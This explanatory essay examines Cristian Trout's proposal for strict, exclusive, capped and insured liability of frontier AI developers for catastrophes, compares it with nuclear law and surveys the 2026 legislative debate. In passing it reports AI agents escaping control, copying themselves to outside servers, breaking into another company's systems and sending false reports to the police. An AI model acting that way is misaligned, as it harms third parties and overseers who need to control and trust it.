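# Cristian Trout's case for strict liability on frontier AI developers for catastrophes

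## What Trout proposes and the nuclear law it is modelled on

Cristian Trout has proposed a special liability regime for catastrophes caused by frontier AI, the most advanced AI systems. The developer would pay for the harm even if it had not been careless. Nobody else involved, such as a business that built a product on the model, would owe the victims anything. The law would cap the developer's liability for each event and require it to carry insurance. Trout modelled the regime on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 US law on accidents at nuclear power plants.

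Trout first made the proposal as an independent researcher, in a short paper for a 2024 workshop on generative AI and law. A companion paper for the same workshop, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), added a government scheme for losses that private insurers could not cover. Trout later became a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance and could gain if the law required developers to buy it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a long article published in December 2025, discloses the affiliation and states that AIUC did not fund the research. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which both support research on AI risk, funded it.

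### Negligence and strict liability

In a liability claim, someone who has suffered harm demands money from the person or firm they hold legally responsible. If the two sides do not settle, a court decides. Under a negligence rule, the defendant is liable only if the claimant shows that it took less than reasonable care. The textbook test of reasonable care, named after the American judge Learned Hand, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would avert. Suppose a further round of safety testing would lower the chance of a $3 billion accident by one in a thousand. The testing would then avert $3 million in expected harm. A developer that skips it to save $1 million is negligent, but if the testing would have cost $5 million, skipping it was reasonable and the victims of the accident get nothing. Courts rarely do this arithmetic and, as Trout notes, mostly compare the defendant's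 conduct with the best practice of its industry.

Under strict liability, which Trout sometimes calls "no-fault", the claimant must prove the harm and that the defendant caused it, but need not prove that the defendant was careless. A developer that took every sensible precaution therefore owes as much as a reckless one.

### The terms of the proposal

Liability falls on the developer of a frontier model, such as OpenAI. Where the frontier begins is less clear. The government scheme in the companion paper would apply to models above a threshold of "effective compute", the number of calculations used in training multiplied by a factor for algorithmic efficiency, which a government agency would estimate. Trout gives no figure for the threshold. The 2025 article refers to a few developers at the very frontier. Trout calls these developers the least-cost avoiders, meaning that they can prevent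 the harm most cheaply, but this claim needs a separate defence.

Developers would owe compensation to third parties, meaning people who are not their customers. The 2025 article restates the proposal as covering "non-product catastrophic accidents". Its example is a model still in testing that copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Its example of a product accident is a coding agent that introduces a bug into a customer's core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns. Shutdowns on that scale would also hurt people who had never dealt with either company, so one event could fall partly inside the regime and partly outside it.

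The regime applies only to what Trout calls a Critical AI Occurrence, or CAIO: an event that causes, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Ordinary law would still govern a chatbot's bad advice or a copyright dispute. Trout offers several candidate criteria for marking off a CAIO:

- a monetary threshold for the damage;
- the technical failure mode, such as a model escaping its developer's control;
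- the type of threat, such as a biological weapon;
- what was hit, such as a power grid.

These criteria would cover different events. A monetary threshold is the easiest to write into a statute, but nobody may know the total loss until years after the event, and for a near miss someone would have to estimate a loss that never happened. A criterion based on the failure mode could catch near misses, but investigators would have to establish what went wrong inside the model before anyone knew which liability rule applied.

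Once an event counts as a CAIO, the developer's liability has four features. It is strict, and the developer's only defenses are that the claimant failed to limit the damage or wrongfully caused the event. It is exclusive, which lawyers also call channeling: the developer bears all the liability, and victims cannot sue the cloud provider, the firm that deployed the model or anyone else in the supply chain. It is limited by a cap on what the developer can be made to pay for one event. And it is insured, so that victims can be paid even if the developer lacks the money. How high the cap should be is disputed separately, as is whether insurers would do more than pay claims.

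### What the short paper leaves undrafted

Trout's 2024 paper does not settle who declares a CAIO. This matters because the label both burdens and benefits the developer. A victim with weak evidence of carelessness would want it, since it removes the need to prove fault. A developer facing a strong negligence case for more than the cap might want it just as much. A deployer would nearly always want it, because exclusivity would release the deployer from all liability. If courts had to decide case by case whether an event was a CAIO, much of the litigation that strict liability is meant to avoid could return as disputes over the label.

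Near misses are also a difficulty because liability law works through compensation, and an event that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe may leave nobody to compensate. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had no detectable effect on anyone's health, yet insurers still paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, including living expenses for evacuated families and lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. But if someone shuts down a model an hour before it would do damage, there might be no such claims. The CAIO label could still trigger an official investigation, a duty to report or a higher insurance premium, but the proposal would have to specify which.

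It is also unclear whether misuse by a third party counts. Trout writes that regulation through insurance can reduce harm only from accidents, not from intentional attacks or misuse, because an injurer cannot insure its own deliberate wrongs. Yet the same article proposes forbidding insurers to exclude chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and a later post, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), lists bioterrorism among the catastrophes that AI might enable. These positions are compatible if a terrorist's attack counts as an accident for the developer, who did not intend its safeguards to fail. American nuclear law takes roughly this approach, covering incidents that result from theft or sabotage but not acts of war. An AI statute would need to make the same choice explicitly.

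### How the Price-Anderson Act works

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lifted a federal restriction on private possession of substantial quantities of nuclear fuel. (Trout's 2025 article dates the first commercial licenses to 1946, the year of the earlier, restrictive statute.) Lack of insurance then held companies back, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a 2021 report to Congress by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. A major accident seemed unlikely, but the claims from one could have exhausted every available policy and left the plant's owner to pay the rest.

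Insurers hesitated because the possible loss was enormous and hard to predict. There were also very few reactors to spread it over, so premium income would be small. Power companies and their suppliers indicated that they would probably stay out of the industry unless liability was limited. A General Electric representative was among those who testified to Congress in 1957.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped total liability for one accident at $560 million, about $5 billion in 2019 money. The plant's operator bought $60 million of insurance, the most then available, and the federal government promised to cover the next $500 million. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a levy on the industry. If an accident exhausted the damaged plant's own insurance, the owner of every large reactor in the country would have to contribute up to $5 million per reactor. When the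 80th large reactor received its license in November 1982, the levy could raise $400 million. Together with $160 million of insurance, this covered the full $560 million, so the government's obligation for large operating reactors effectively ended.

Both the insurance and the levy have grown a good deal since. The current order of payment is as follows, with figures from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* of July 2025.

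| Source of money | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site of the accident | The private insurance pool, from annual premiums | $500 million |
| Levy after the accident | Owners of the 95 reactors in the scheme | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in all |
| Surcharge of 5 percent on the levy | The same owners | About $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in all |
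| Further relief | Taxpayers, if Congress so decides | No fixed sum |

The total available before Congress gets involved is a little over $16 billion. The industry would have to raise nearly all of it after the accident through the levy, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) describes as a form of self-insurance. Congress has extended the Act to the end of 2065.

This law makes liability "strict" and "exclusive" more in its effects than in its text. The 1957 Act did not make operators strictly liable. That changed in 1966, when Congress created the category of an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", on which the CAIO is evidently modelled. If the NRC declares one, a waiver of legal defenses takes effect. Arceneaux and colleagues explain that a claimant then has to show only an injury or property damage, its value in money, and a causal link to the radioactive material released. Congress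 chose this route because many states at the time had no strict liability law that would apply to a nuclear accident. Without a declaration, as after a smaller incident, the claimant has to rely on ordinary law.

Exclusivity is also indirect. The operator must pay, and its financial protection extends to anyone else who may be legally liable for the accident, which is known as "omnibus" coverage. At Three Mile Island, it protected the companies that had supplied design, engineering, maintenance and equipment. Such companies remain legally liable, but victims don't need to sue them because the operator's coverage pays in any case. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), which represents contractors with an interest in keeping this protection, likewise says the channeling results from the omnibus feature and describes the waivers as "a type of 'no-fault' coverage".

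Trout's version would therefore go further than Price-Anderson, the American law it is modelled on. A firm that deployed a frontier model would be immune from suit, whereas a reactor supplier can be sued but has its damages paid by someone else. If a legislature copied Price-Anderson closely, deployers could still be named in lawsuits and face the resulting legal work and bad publicity, even if the developer's insurance paid every judgment.

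### How far the analogy carries

Nuclear power is unusually well suited to liability. In 2020 the United States had 94 operating reactors at 56 sites, each with a license and a known operator. The hazard is radiation released from a particular place, and instruments can detect it. Proving that radiation caused a given cancer can be very hard, but there is seldom doubt about which reactor the radiation came from.

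Unlike a nuclear plant, software has no fixed site. A developer can serve one model to millions of users, and other firms can alter it, connect it to their own tools and run it alongside competitors' models. Trout concedes part of this difficulty in a footnote: without significant changes to liability law, developers would probably escape liability for various harms that arise when many AI agents interact, because causation is hard to attribute. Strict liability would not solve this, since victims would no longer have to prove fault but would still have to prove causation. Exclusivity helps somewhat because the victim need not argue over how to divide blame between developer and deployer, but the victim must still identify the model.

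Price-Anderson's funding model also fits AI imperfectly, because it raises most of its money by spreading the cost of one accident over 95 reactors. Five AI developers paying the same $158 million each would raise $790 million. Companies of that size could conceivably pay more, but the loss would still fall on very few firms. Congress capped liability in 1957 to attract an industry that was threatening to stay away, whereas AI developers entered the market without any such promise. A cap for them therefore needs another justification, such as making the risk small enough to insure.

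Trout's best reply is that nuclear power also began as a very large risk with almost no record of losses, and insurers covered it once Congress had intervened. Trout observes that every new risk lacks a history. AI is the easier case in one respect, because testers can cheaply attack a live system to find out how it fails (red-teaming), which nobody can do with a working reactor. These points answer the objection that a lack of data makes AI uninsurable in principle. They help less with estimating how often rare disasters will happen, since a test may show that a model can assist an attack but not how often anyone will try. Trout also accepts that the speed of change in AI is a warranted concern. A reactor may run for 40 years, but an AI model may be replaced within months of an insurer testing it.

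## Why developers should pay without proof of fault, and why they alone

### Costs that fall on outsiders

Most of the loss from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who have no dealings with the developer, which economists call a negative externality. A developer that will not have to pay for that loss has too little reason to prevent it. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) calls strict liability "a natural choice" largely because it would make the company that created the risk pay for the loss.

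Customers can protect themselves to some degree. If a coding agent keeps damaging its users' systems, businesses stop buying it, and the developer loses money regardless of the law. Bystanders can't apply this pressure because they aren't the ones buying the product. Trout reports in the 2025 article that economic research on product liability has produced mixed results, and that more liability sometimes makes little or no difference to safety. Trout therefore expects liability to matter more for accidents that hurt third parties.

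The harm a developer causes depends on how carefully it works and how much it does. Trout compares this to driving, where the care level is how cautiously someone drives each mile and the activity level is how many miles they drive. For an AI developer, care includes testing a model before release, and activity includes training more models, releasing them sooner and running more copies. A negligence rule mainly affects care. A developer that meets the standard of care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so those accidents give it no reason to do less. Strict liability gives it a reason by making it pay for them. Trout thinks activity levels in the industry are plausibly too high, because the race for market share is likely to push companies to deploy faster and more widely than is good for society.

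### What a victim would have to prove

Frontier AI has few settled practices that courts could use to judge whether a developer took reasonable care. Trout describes its standards as still in flux and notes that no firm has more than a few years' experience with the technology. Where a custom does exist, it may be too lax. If every developer skips the same precaution, each can cite the others' conduct to argue that it was careful enough.

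Suppose a developer with ample assets is about to release a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 billion loss. A $20 million precaution, which no other developer takes, would halve that chance. The expected loss would fall from $100 million to $50 million, so the precaution would save $30 million more than it costs. The liability rule determines whether the developer takes it.

| Liability rule | Developer's expected cost without the precaution | Developer's expected cost with it | Cheaper choice |
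|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, judged by industry custom | $0 | $20 million | Skip it |
| Negligence, judged by costs and benefits | $100 million | $20 million | Take it |
| Strict liability | $100 million | $70 million | Take it |

If the court looks to custom, the developer has met the standard and owes nothing whether or not it takes the precaution, so taking it only adds expense. A court that applied the Learned Hand test properly would find it negligent to omit the precaution, so the developer would take it to avoid that finding. Under strict liability, the court does not need to know that the precaution exists. The advantage of strict liability in encouraging care therefore depends on courts following custom or lacking information.

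Strict liability can also deter a careful developer from releasing a model. On the same figures, the developer expects to pay $20 million under negligence and $70 million under strict liability. If it stood to earn $60 million from the release before these costs, it would release the model under negligence but not under strict liability. Society would be worse off without the release if other people would have gained more than $10 million from the model beyond what they paid for it. Trout accepts that frontier AI may bring large benefits of this kind, and gives them as a reason to keep insurance premiums affordable.

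Victims may also struggle to get evidence. The developer holds the records of how it trained and tested a model, and of any warnings from its staff. A lawsuit can force it to hand over some of them, but the victim has to know what to ask for and find experts who can interpret it. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of model legislation from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, calls proof of negligence "an impossible burden" in these circumstances. "Impossible" is too strong, because courts can demand documents, but the burden would be heavy.

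Trout came to this point gradually. The 2024 paper recommends strict liability because it is more predictable and produces less litigation, and barely discusses how hard it is for victims to prove fault. In the January 2026 essay, Trout writes that removing the need to prove negligence would "eliminate legal ambiguity altogether". Some ambiguity would remain, because victims would still have to prove causation.

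An incident in July 2026 showed how hard that could be. An OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realize it was responsible until nearly a week later, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

Developers also have less incentive to take care when causation is hard to prove. In the example above, the precaution saves the developer $50 million in expected damages only if victims can always trace the loss to its model. If they can trace it half the time, the precaution saves $25 million and is still worth buying. If they can trace it less than 40 percent of the time, the developer does better to skip the precaution, even under strict liability.

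### Cutting liability instead of harm

A company can reduce the damages it expects to pay without making anyone safer, for example by destroying records of its carelessness. Trout considers this gap between harm and liability the most severe way regulation through insurance can fail. After a cyberattack, some insurers provide lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This lowers the company's legal risk, but the company learns less about how the attackers got in. Trout also cites research on employment insurance that found insurers mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits and did less to promote a healthy workplace.

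Under strict liability, a developer gains little by hiding evidence of carelessness, since the victim doesn't have to prove it. But the victim must still prove causation, so developers still have a reason to hide evidence of that. A developer that kept poor logs of what its agents did might escape claims that a more open competitor would have to pay. Trout therefore calls for transparency requirements as well as clearer liability, and points to laws that require companies to disclose data breaches.

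Negligence creates a further problem if one insurer covers the whole industry, as Trout expects would happen under a well-designed insurance requirement. When courts judge care by industry practice, that practice determines how much the insurer pays. The insurer gains by bringing a lagging developer up to the common standard, but it may lose by funding research that raises the standard, because policyholders that fell short of the new one would become liable. It would therefore have little reason to promote the $20 million precaution in the example, and might even oppose it. Under strict liability, the insurer pays for every loss, so it saves money when a precaution halves the chance of a loss.

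This part of the argument is theoretical, and Trout acknowledges that even under a negligence rule, an insurer might push for higher standards if the risks were very large or if better practice made its losses easier to predict.

Trout cites workers' compensation, under which American employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault, as historical evidence. Trout writes that once the law had clearly assigned liability to employers in the 1910s, insurers' inspectors and safety engineers set to work, and better technology and safety practices cut injury rates by 50 percent between 1926 and 1945.

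It is hard to know how much of that fall the law caused. The period begins about a decade after the change and includes the Depression and the Second World War, which altered who worked, in which industries and at what pace. Machinery would also have improved under any liability rule. Comparing states that adopted the system early with states that adopted it late would be better evidence than a national trend. Even a clear effect would reflect the combination of strict liability, insurance and fixed benefits, so it could not be attributed to strict liability alone. Workplace injuries were also common enough for insurers to learn from thousands of claims what worked, whereas insurers of AI catastrophes would probably have far fewer claims to learn from.

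Trout's 2025 article also mentions evidence from American car insurance that fits the deterrence argument less well. Under "no-fault" insurance, which despite its name is not strict liability, injured people claim on their own policies and the driver who hit them faces less liability. If liability strongly affected how carefully people drive, accidents should have increased in the states that adopted no-fault insurance. Trout reports that a large body of research has found no conclusive evidence of an increase. However, drivers also have their own safety as a reason to be careful, and Trout cites the view that car accidents are unrepresentative because drivers endanger one another about equally.

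### Why only the developer should pay

The reasons for dropping fault do not determine who should pay, since a law could impose strict liability on the deployer or on everyone in the supply chain. Trout chooses the developer mainly as the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost. The 2024 paper relies on work about smaller AI harms by Miriam Buiten, Alexandre de Streel and Martin Peitz, among others, which found that this party is usually the developer. A business using a model can check its output and restrict its tasks, but its influence shrinks as the model acts more independently and as the developer knows more about the model than the business does. Trout infers that developers are even more clearly the least-cost avoiders of frontier catastrophes.

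The argument for holding only developers liable is convincing when a model escapes during testing, because there is no deployer, but less so when a customer has connected the model to dangerous equipment. Trout does not return to the question in the 2025 article, but refers to a growing consensus among scholars, subject to a range of caveats, and leaves the debate to others. The article's economic analysis concentrates on accidents that only the injurer can prevent, so it cannot show how much a deployer's precautions matter. Trout also largely avoids choosing a liability regime, but concludes that strict and exclusive liability would work well with insurance.

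Another argument rests on fairness. The legal scholar George Fletcher held that strict liability is appropriate when one party imposes a much greater risk on another than it receives in return. Two motorists endanger each other about equally, but an aircraft endangers the people in the houses below far more than they endanger it. Anat Lior applied this idea to AI, and Trout extends it to catastrophes, where the imbalance would be stark. This argument supports paying victims without proof of fault, but it does little to distinguish the developer from the deployer, since both may impose a risk that the victim does not return.

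Making developers exclusively liable would also reduce the number of lawsuits and let insurers offer more cover. If one model failure could produce claims against a developer, a cloud provider and 20 deployers, each would want its own policy, and insurers would have to hold capital in case all 22 policies paid out at once. If only the developer could be liable, the same capital could support one large policy. Exclusivity could also protect insurers from being sued over their safety advice, a risk that sometimes keeps them from giving it. Channeling liability to the cloud provider would have the same advantages, so the choice of the developer still depends on least-cost avoidance.

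### Objections

If deployers owe nothing, they have less reason to be careful. Suppose an electricity company lets an AI agent operate its switches without human approval, and the agent causes a regional blackout. The company could have prevented this cheaply, but the developer would pay. Trout's point that deployers matter less as models become more autonomous only partly answers this, since the deployer decides how much autonomy to allow. The developer could refuse to serve customers who skip safeguards, or charge them more. The electricity company would also bear its own losses, and ordinary law would still cover smaller accidents. A statute could also let the developer recover money from a reckless deployer after paying the victims. Such a right, which Trout's 2024 paper does not mention, would bring back some of the litigation that exclusivity is supposed to prevent.

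Contracts don't help a developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and run the model on their own machines. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, lists the possible loss of open-source AI as one of the big downsides of strict liability. One reply is that the developer still controls whether to publish. If it cannot supervise what happens next, it should weigh the possible harm beforehand, and strict liability gives it a reason to do so.

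Making developers alone liable is harder to defend for open models. Someone who removed a model's safeguards would owe the victims nothing, unless the statute treated that person as a developer too. If the original developer were beyond the reach of American courts, the victims might have nobody to sue.

Strict liability could also discourage innovation and keep new companies out. Trout's 2024 paper acknowledges both concerns. It reports that scholars are uncertain about the effect on innovation, and the 2025 article adds that liability has encouraged innovation at some levels and discouraged it at others. As for new companies, Trout cites researchers who expect the industry to become a natural monopoly anyway. That reply is weak while several companies are still competing at the frontier, because driving some of them out would be a real loss. A better reply is that the proposal covers only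 frontier developers, so a start-up that builds on someone else's model would owe nothing for a catastrophe. Kahn also worries that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may well prefer to do the work itself.

Someone concerned mainly with safety could accept Trout's whole argument and still think strict liability is the wrong priority. It takes effect only after a disaster, through slow lawsuits, and adds little where a court would have found negligence anyway. Campaigners might achieve more by pressing for testing or disclosure. State legislatures have so far taken that approach. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank the American Enterprise Institute.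 Trout replies that liability is meant to complement regulation, not replace it. Liability also doesn't require the government to know which precautions work. But political attention is limited, and Trout's case doesn't show that strict liability should come first.

### The liability debate of 2026

By the summer of 2026 others were making similar arguments, generally starting from a different part of the law. American courts already apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. Porcaro, writing in July after the OpenAI incident, proposed treating advanced AI the same way. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, published the same month, does so for catastrophic harm.

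The bill comes closest to Trout's design. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, makes their developers strictly liable, and exempts deployers, cloud providers and users. It also sets numbers that Trout left open. A catastrophe means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over any 12 months. Near misses do not count. A developer that releases a model's weights remains liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions.

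The bill's differences from Trout's proposal matter as much as the similarities. The institute's summary mentions neither a cap nor compulsory insurance. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them. The bill also preserves existing claims, so a victim could apparently still sue a careless deployer for negligence. Only developers would bear the new strict liability, but they would not have the exclusive liability that Trout wants. Deployers would therefore keep some incentive to take care, but the bill would lose much of the saving in litigation and insurance that exclusive liability offers.

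The Trump administration also turned to liability. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks both prefer existing liability law to new regulation. Sacks does not seem to share Trout's view of the danger. He said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Liability can appeal to people who disagree about the risk, because a developer whose models cause no harm pays no damages.

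Existing law, however, is far from what Trout proposes. Legal experts told Eastland that current law might not be strong enough, and few precedents establish how careful developers must be or who pays when an AI agent causes harm. Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Bessent has said the government will not be a "liability shield" for AI companies, but Trout's cap would shield them from liability for losses above it.

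In October the administration told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, after Anthropic admitted that one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. Kahn reports that Anthropic informed the governments involved only months later. Prompt disclosure would help victims prove causation. Trout's regime, however, is confined to frontier models, and Anthropic described the agent as "non-frontier", so the regime might not have applied even if the damage had been catastrophic.

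Congress has not agreed on who in the supply chain should pay. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is closer to Trout's idea in one respect, because it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

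Other bills keep some form of fault. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in 2025, includes liability for developers that fail to take reasonable care, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would require both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to a law firm's alert, Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Unlike Trout's proposal, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would leave doctors, lawyers and other professionals responsible for checking the AI output they rely on, PYMNTS reports. That may suit a doctor reviewing a suggested diagnosis, but if a test model escaped and caused a catastrophe, as in Trout's example, there would be no professional user to hold responsible.

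## Developers who cannot pay: the cap and compulsory insurance

Strict liability gives a developer a reason to take care only up to the amount it can pay. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it has too few assets to cover the damages it could owe. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the extreme example of an AI system killing a million people, where the compensation would bankrupt the developer and leave it with no financial reason to avoid causing even more harm.

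### Why a high cap needs insurance behind it

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. A precaution costing $200 million a year would cut that chance to 0.5 percent. It would save society an average of $500 million a year, so it is worth taking. But the developer cannot lose more than its $10 billion, so the precaution would save it an average of only $50 million a year, and the developer does better financially by skipping it.

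Compulsory insurance can change this if the insurer bases premiums on risk. Suppose the law caps liability at $100 billion and requires insurance for all of it. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be $1 billion a year without the precaution and $500 million with it. The developer would spend $200 million on the precaution to save $500 million. If the cap and the insurance were only $20 billion, the premium would fall from $200 million to $100 million, and the developer would skip the precaution. The precaution pays for itself only if the insured liability is at least $40 billion.

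A developer that could not pay for a catastrophe would not buy insurance voluntarily, because it would be paying to cover damages it could escape through bankruptcy. In 2024, Trout therefore proposed compulsory insurance, with liability capped well above what the developer could pay. Bankruptcy already limits liability in practice, so a higher, insured limit would strengthen the incentive to take care. Trout wanted some cap because premiums would otherwise be prohibitive.

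Trout suggested that a cap much above about $200 billion would reduce developers' activity without making them more careful. Trout offers no data for this figure. The argument relies on developers running out of useful precautions, but a harm of $1 trillion could justify some very expensive ones. Trout also treats lower activity as a drawback, whereas the 2025 article suggests that AI companies are already doing too much too fast. If so, a higher cap might do good by slowing them down.

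Trout also argues that insurance would counter a "winner's curse". The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, and the most successful AI developer may likewise be the one that most underestimates the danger. If a developer put the yearly chance of a $20 billion loss at 0.1 percent and its insurer put it at 1 percent, the developer would expect to lose $20 million a year, but the insurer would charge at least $200 million. Insurers can face the same problem, since the one offering the lowest premium may have underestimated the risk most. Trout cites research suggesting that they guard against this by charging more for uncertain risks.

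### The 2025 change of view

By December 2025, Trout had concluded that judgment-proofness, the inability to pay damages, was not the industry's main problem, and wrote that this "came as a surprise". Trout examined whether each developer could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, which Trout takes to be the most that commercial insurance can cover. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions. Some companies hold several policies, but Trout estimates that these add up to no more than $20 billion.

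| Developer | Finances in mid-2025, as Trout reports them | Could it pay $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Revenues in the hundreds of billions, market values in the trillions | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI | Revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024, valuation of $300 billion | Only by raising more money |
| Anthropic | Annualized revenue of about $2 billion, valuation of about $60 billion | Probably not, unless investors stepped in |
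| xAI | Annualized revenue of $100 million, valuation of $80 billion, backing from Elon Musk | More likely than the other start-ups |
| Mistral, Cohere | Annualized revenue of about $30 million and $100 million | Probably not |

In mid-2025, Trout already thought Anthropic more likely than the other smaller start-ups to be able to raise the money to cover a large liability, provided its investors were not scared off. Its revenue has grown several-fold since then. It might still have to raise money, because it has committed to large payments for computing, and a catastrophe could drive away the customers and investors it would need. Even so, it now looks likely to survive a $20 billion liability, which supports Trout's conclusion.

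A developer could pass this test and still be unable to pay for some catastrophes. Trout chose $20 billion because insurers might cover that much, but a disaster could cost far more. In the January 2026 essay, Trout puts the cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion worldwide, and the cost of the coronavirus pandemic at roughly $16 trillion for the United States alone. The test does show that $20 billion of insurance would add little to what the richest developers already have at stake.

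The simple model may also understate how much a start-up's owners have to lose. Trout draws on the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who point out that owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its current assets. If investors valued the $10 billion developer in the example at $60 billion, its owners could lose all of that in bankruptcy. Halving the risk would then be worth $300 million a year to them, enough to justify the precaution. But Evans and Gilpatric also find that a company takes less care when its main fear is failing commercially. Trout thinks the most pressing fear for many AI start-ups is falling behind competitors.

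Trout now gives more weight to four other problems, which can affect even a company that could pay:

- **Racing.** Work on rare disasters wins few customers, so a developer competing for market share puts its money elsewhere. Trout cites reports of rushed safety tests and OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems.
- **Underfunded safety research.** A developer pays the full cost of its research, but its competitors can use many of the results.
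- **Shared reputation.** One company's accident could turn the public against the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. Each developer gains from the others' caution and would prefer not to pay for its own.
- **Overconfidence.** Start-up founders tend to be optimistic, and young companies often neglect rare but severe risks.

To support this ranking, Trout asks whether Sam Altman and Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. Trout's gut answer is no. This is a problem for the proposal, because if having $80 billion at stake would not change their behavior much, a higher premium might not either. The revised case therefore relies more on insurers requiring safeguards and funding research than on the price they charge.

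### The preferred mandate

Trout would require only the few developers at the very frontier to carry insurance, and only for specified catastrophes. Each policy would cover about $2 billion or more. Insurers would need a strong financial rating and could not apply their usual exclusions, such as the one for failures of critical infrastructure. Trout contrasts this with a mandate for many companies to buy about $100 million of cover each, mostly for small accidents. Under that mandate, insurers would compete for business but have little reason to study catastrophes.

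The mandate would also bar pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive is not independent of its parent, so it would do little to restrain a company that was moving too fast. Google and Microsoft already have captives, and Naik (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth*, reports that captives are expanding quickly in the market for physical risks to data centers.

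Ordinary insurers probably would not meet the demand. After talking with insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit. The market would probably fail for cover far above $500 million. At the same rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Trout thinks the major developers could afford the premiums, so availability is a bigger obstacle than price.

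Trout's solution is a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it insures. If the companies refused to form one, the government could compel insurers to offer cover through a joint pool. Trout expects a mutual to invest more in safety, and to charge less because it returns surpluses to its members. If a mutual had five members and no reserves or outside reinsurance, a $2 billion claim would cost each member $400 million.

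The mandate would still leave most of a large loss uninsured. In Trout's work, raising the liability cap above $200 billion would no longer make developers more careful, private insurance could cover at most $20 billion, and the minimum policy would be roughly $2 billion. The table applies these figures to the earlier example, with liability capped at $200 billion and premiums that fully reflect risk, and leaves out future profits.

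| Money available for a $100 billion harm | Total | Yearly saving from the $200 million precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own assets | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Its assets and a $2 billion policy | $12 billion | $60 million |
| Its assets and a $20 billion policy | $30 billion | $150 million |
| A policy for the whole loss | $100 billion | $500 million |

The precaution is worth buying only under the last arrangement, which Trout estimates no private insurer could provide. The 2024 design therefore fails for a harm of this size unless the developer is rich or someone else guarantees payment, since a $200 billion cap does not itself provide any money.

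Trout could reply that a $2 billion policy is meant to get the insurer's attention. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million already receive disproportionate scrutiny. But the insurer's savings are also limited, because with $2 billion at stake it gains only $10 million a year from the precaution. If one research program protected five insured developers equally well, the insurer would save $50 million a year. A mutual insurer would have good reason to demand cheap safeguards and to share the cost of moderately expensive research, but little financial reason to insist on a $200 million precaution.

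### Have insurers made dangerous industries safer?

Nuclear power is Trout's main evidence that insurers can judge rare disasters. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected about one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation. The government's 1975 estimate was one in every 20,000 years. Trout reports that a 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

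That is impressive, but premiums also cover expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty, which make the implied risk look higher. The 1981 study appeared two years after Three Mile Island, so the premiums may have reflected that accident. Even an accurate estimate does not in itself make a reactor safer.

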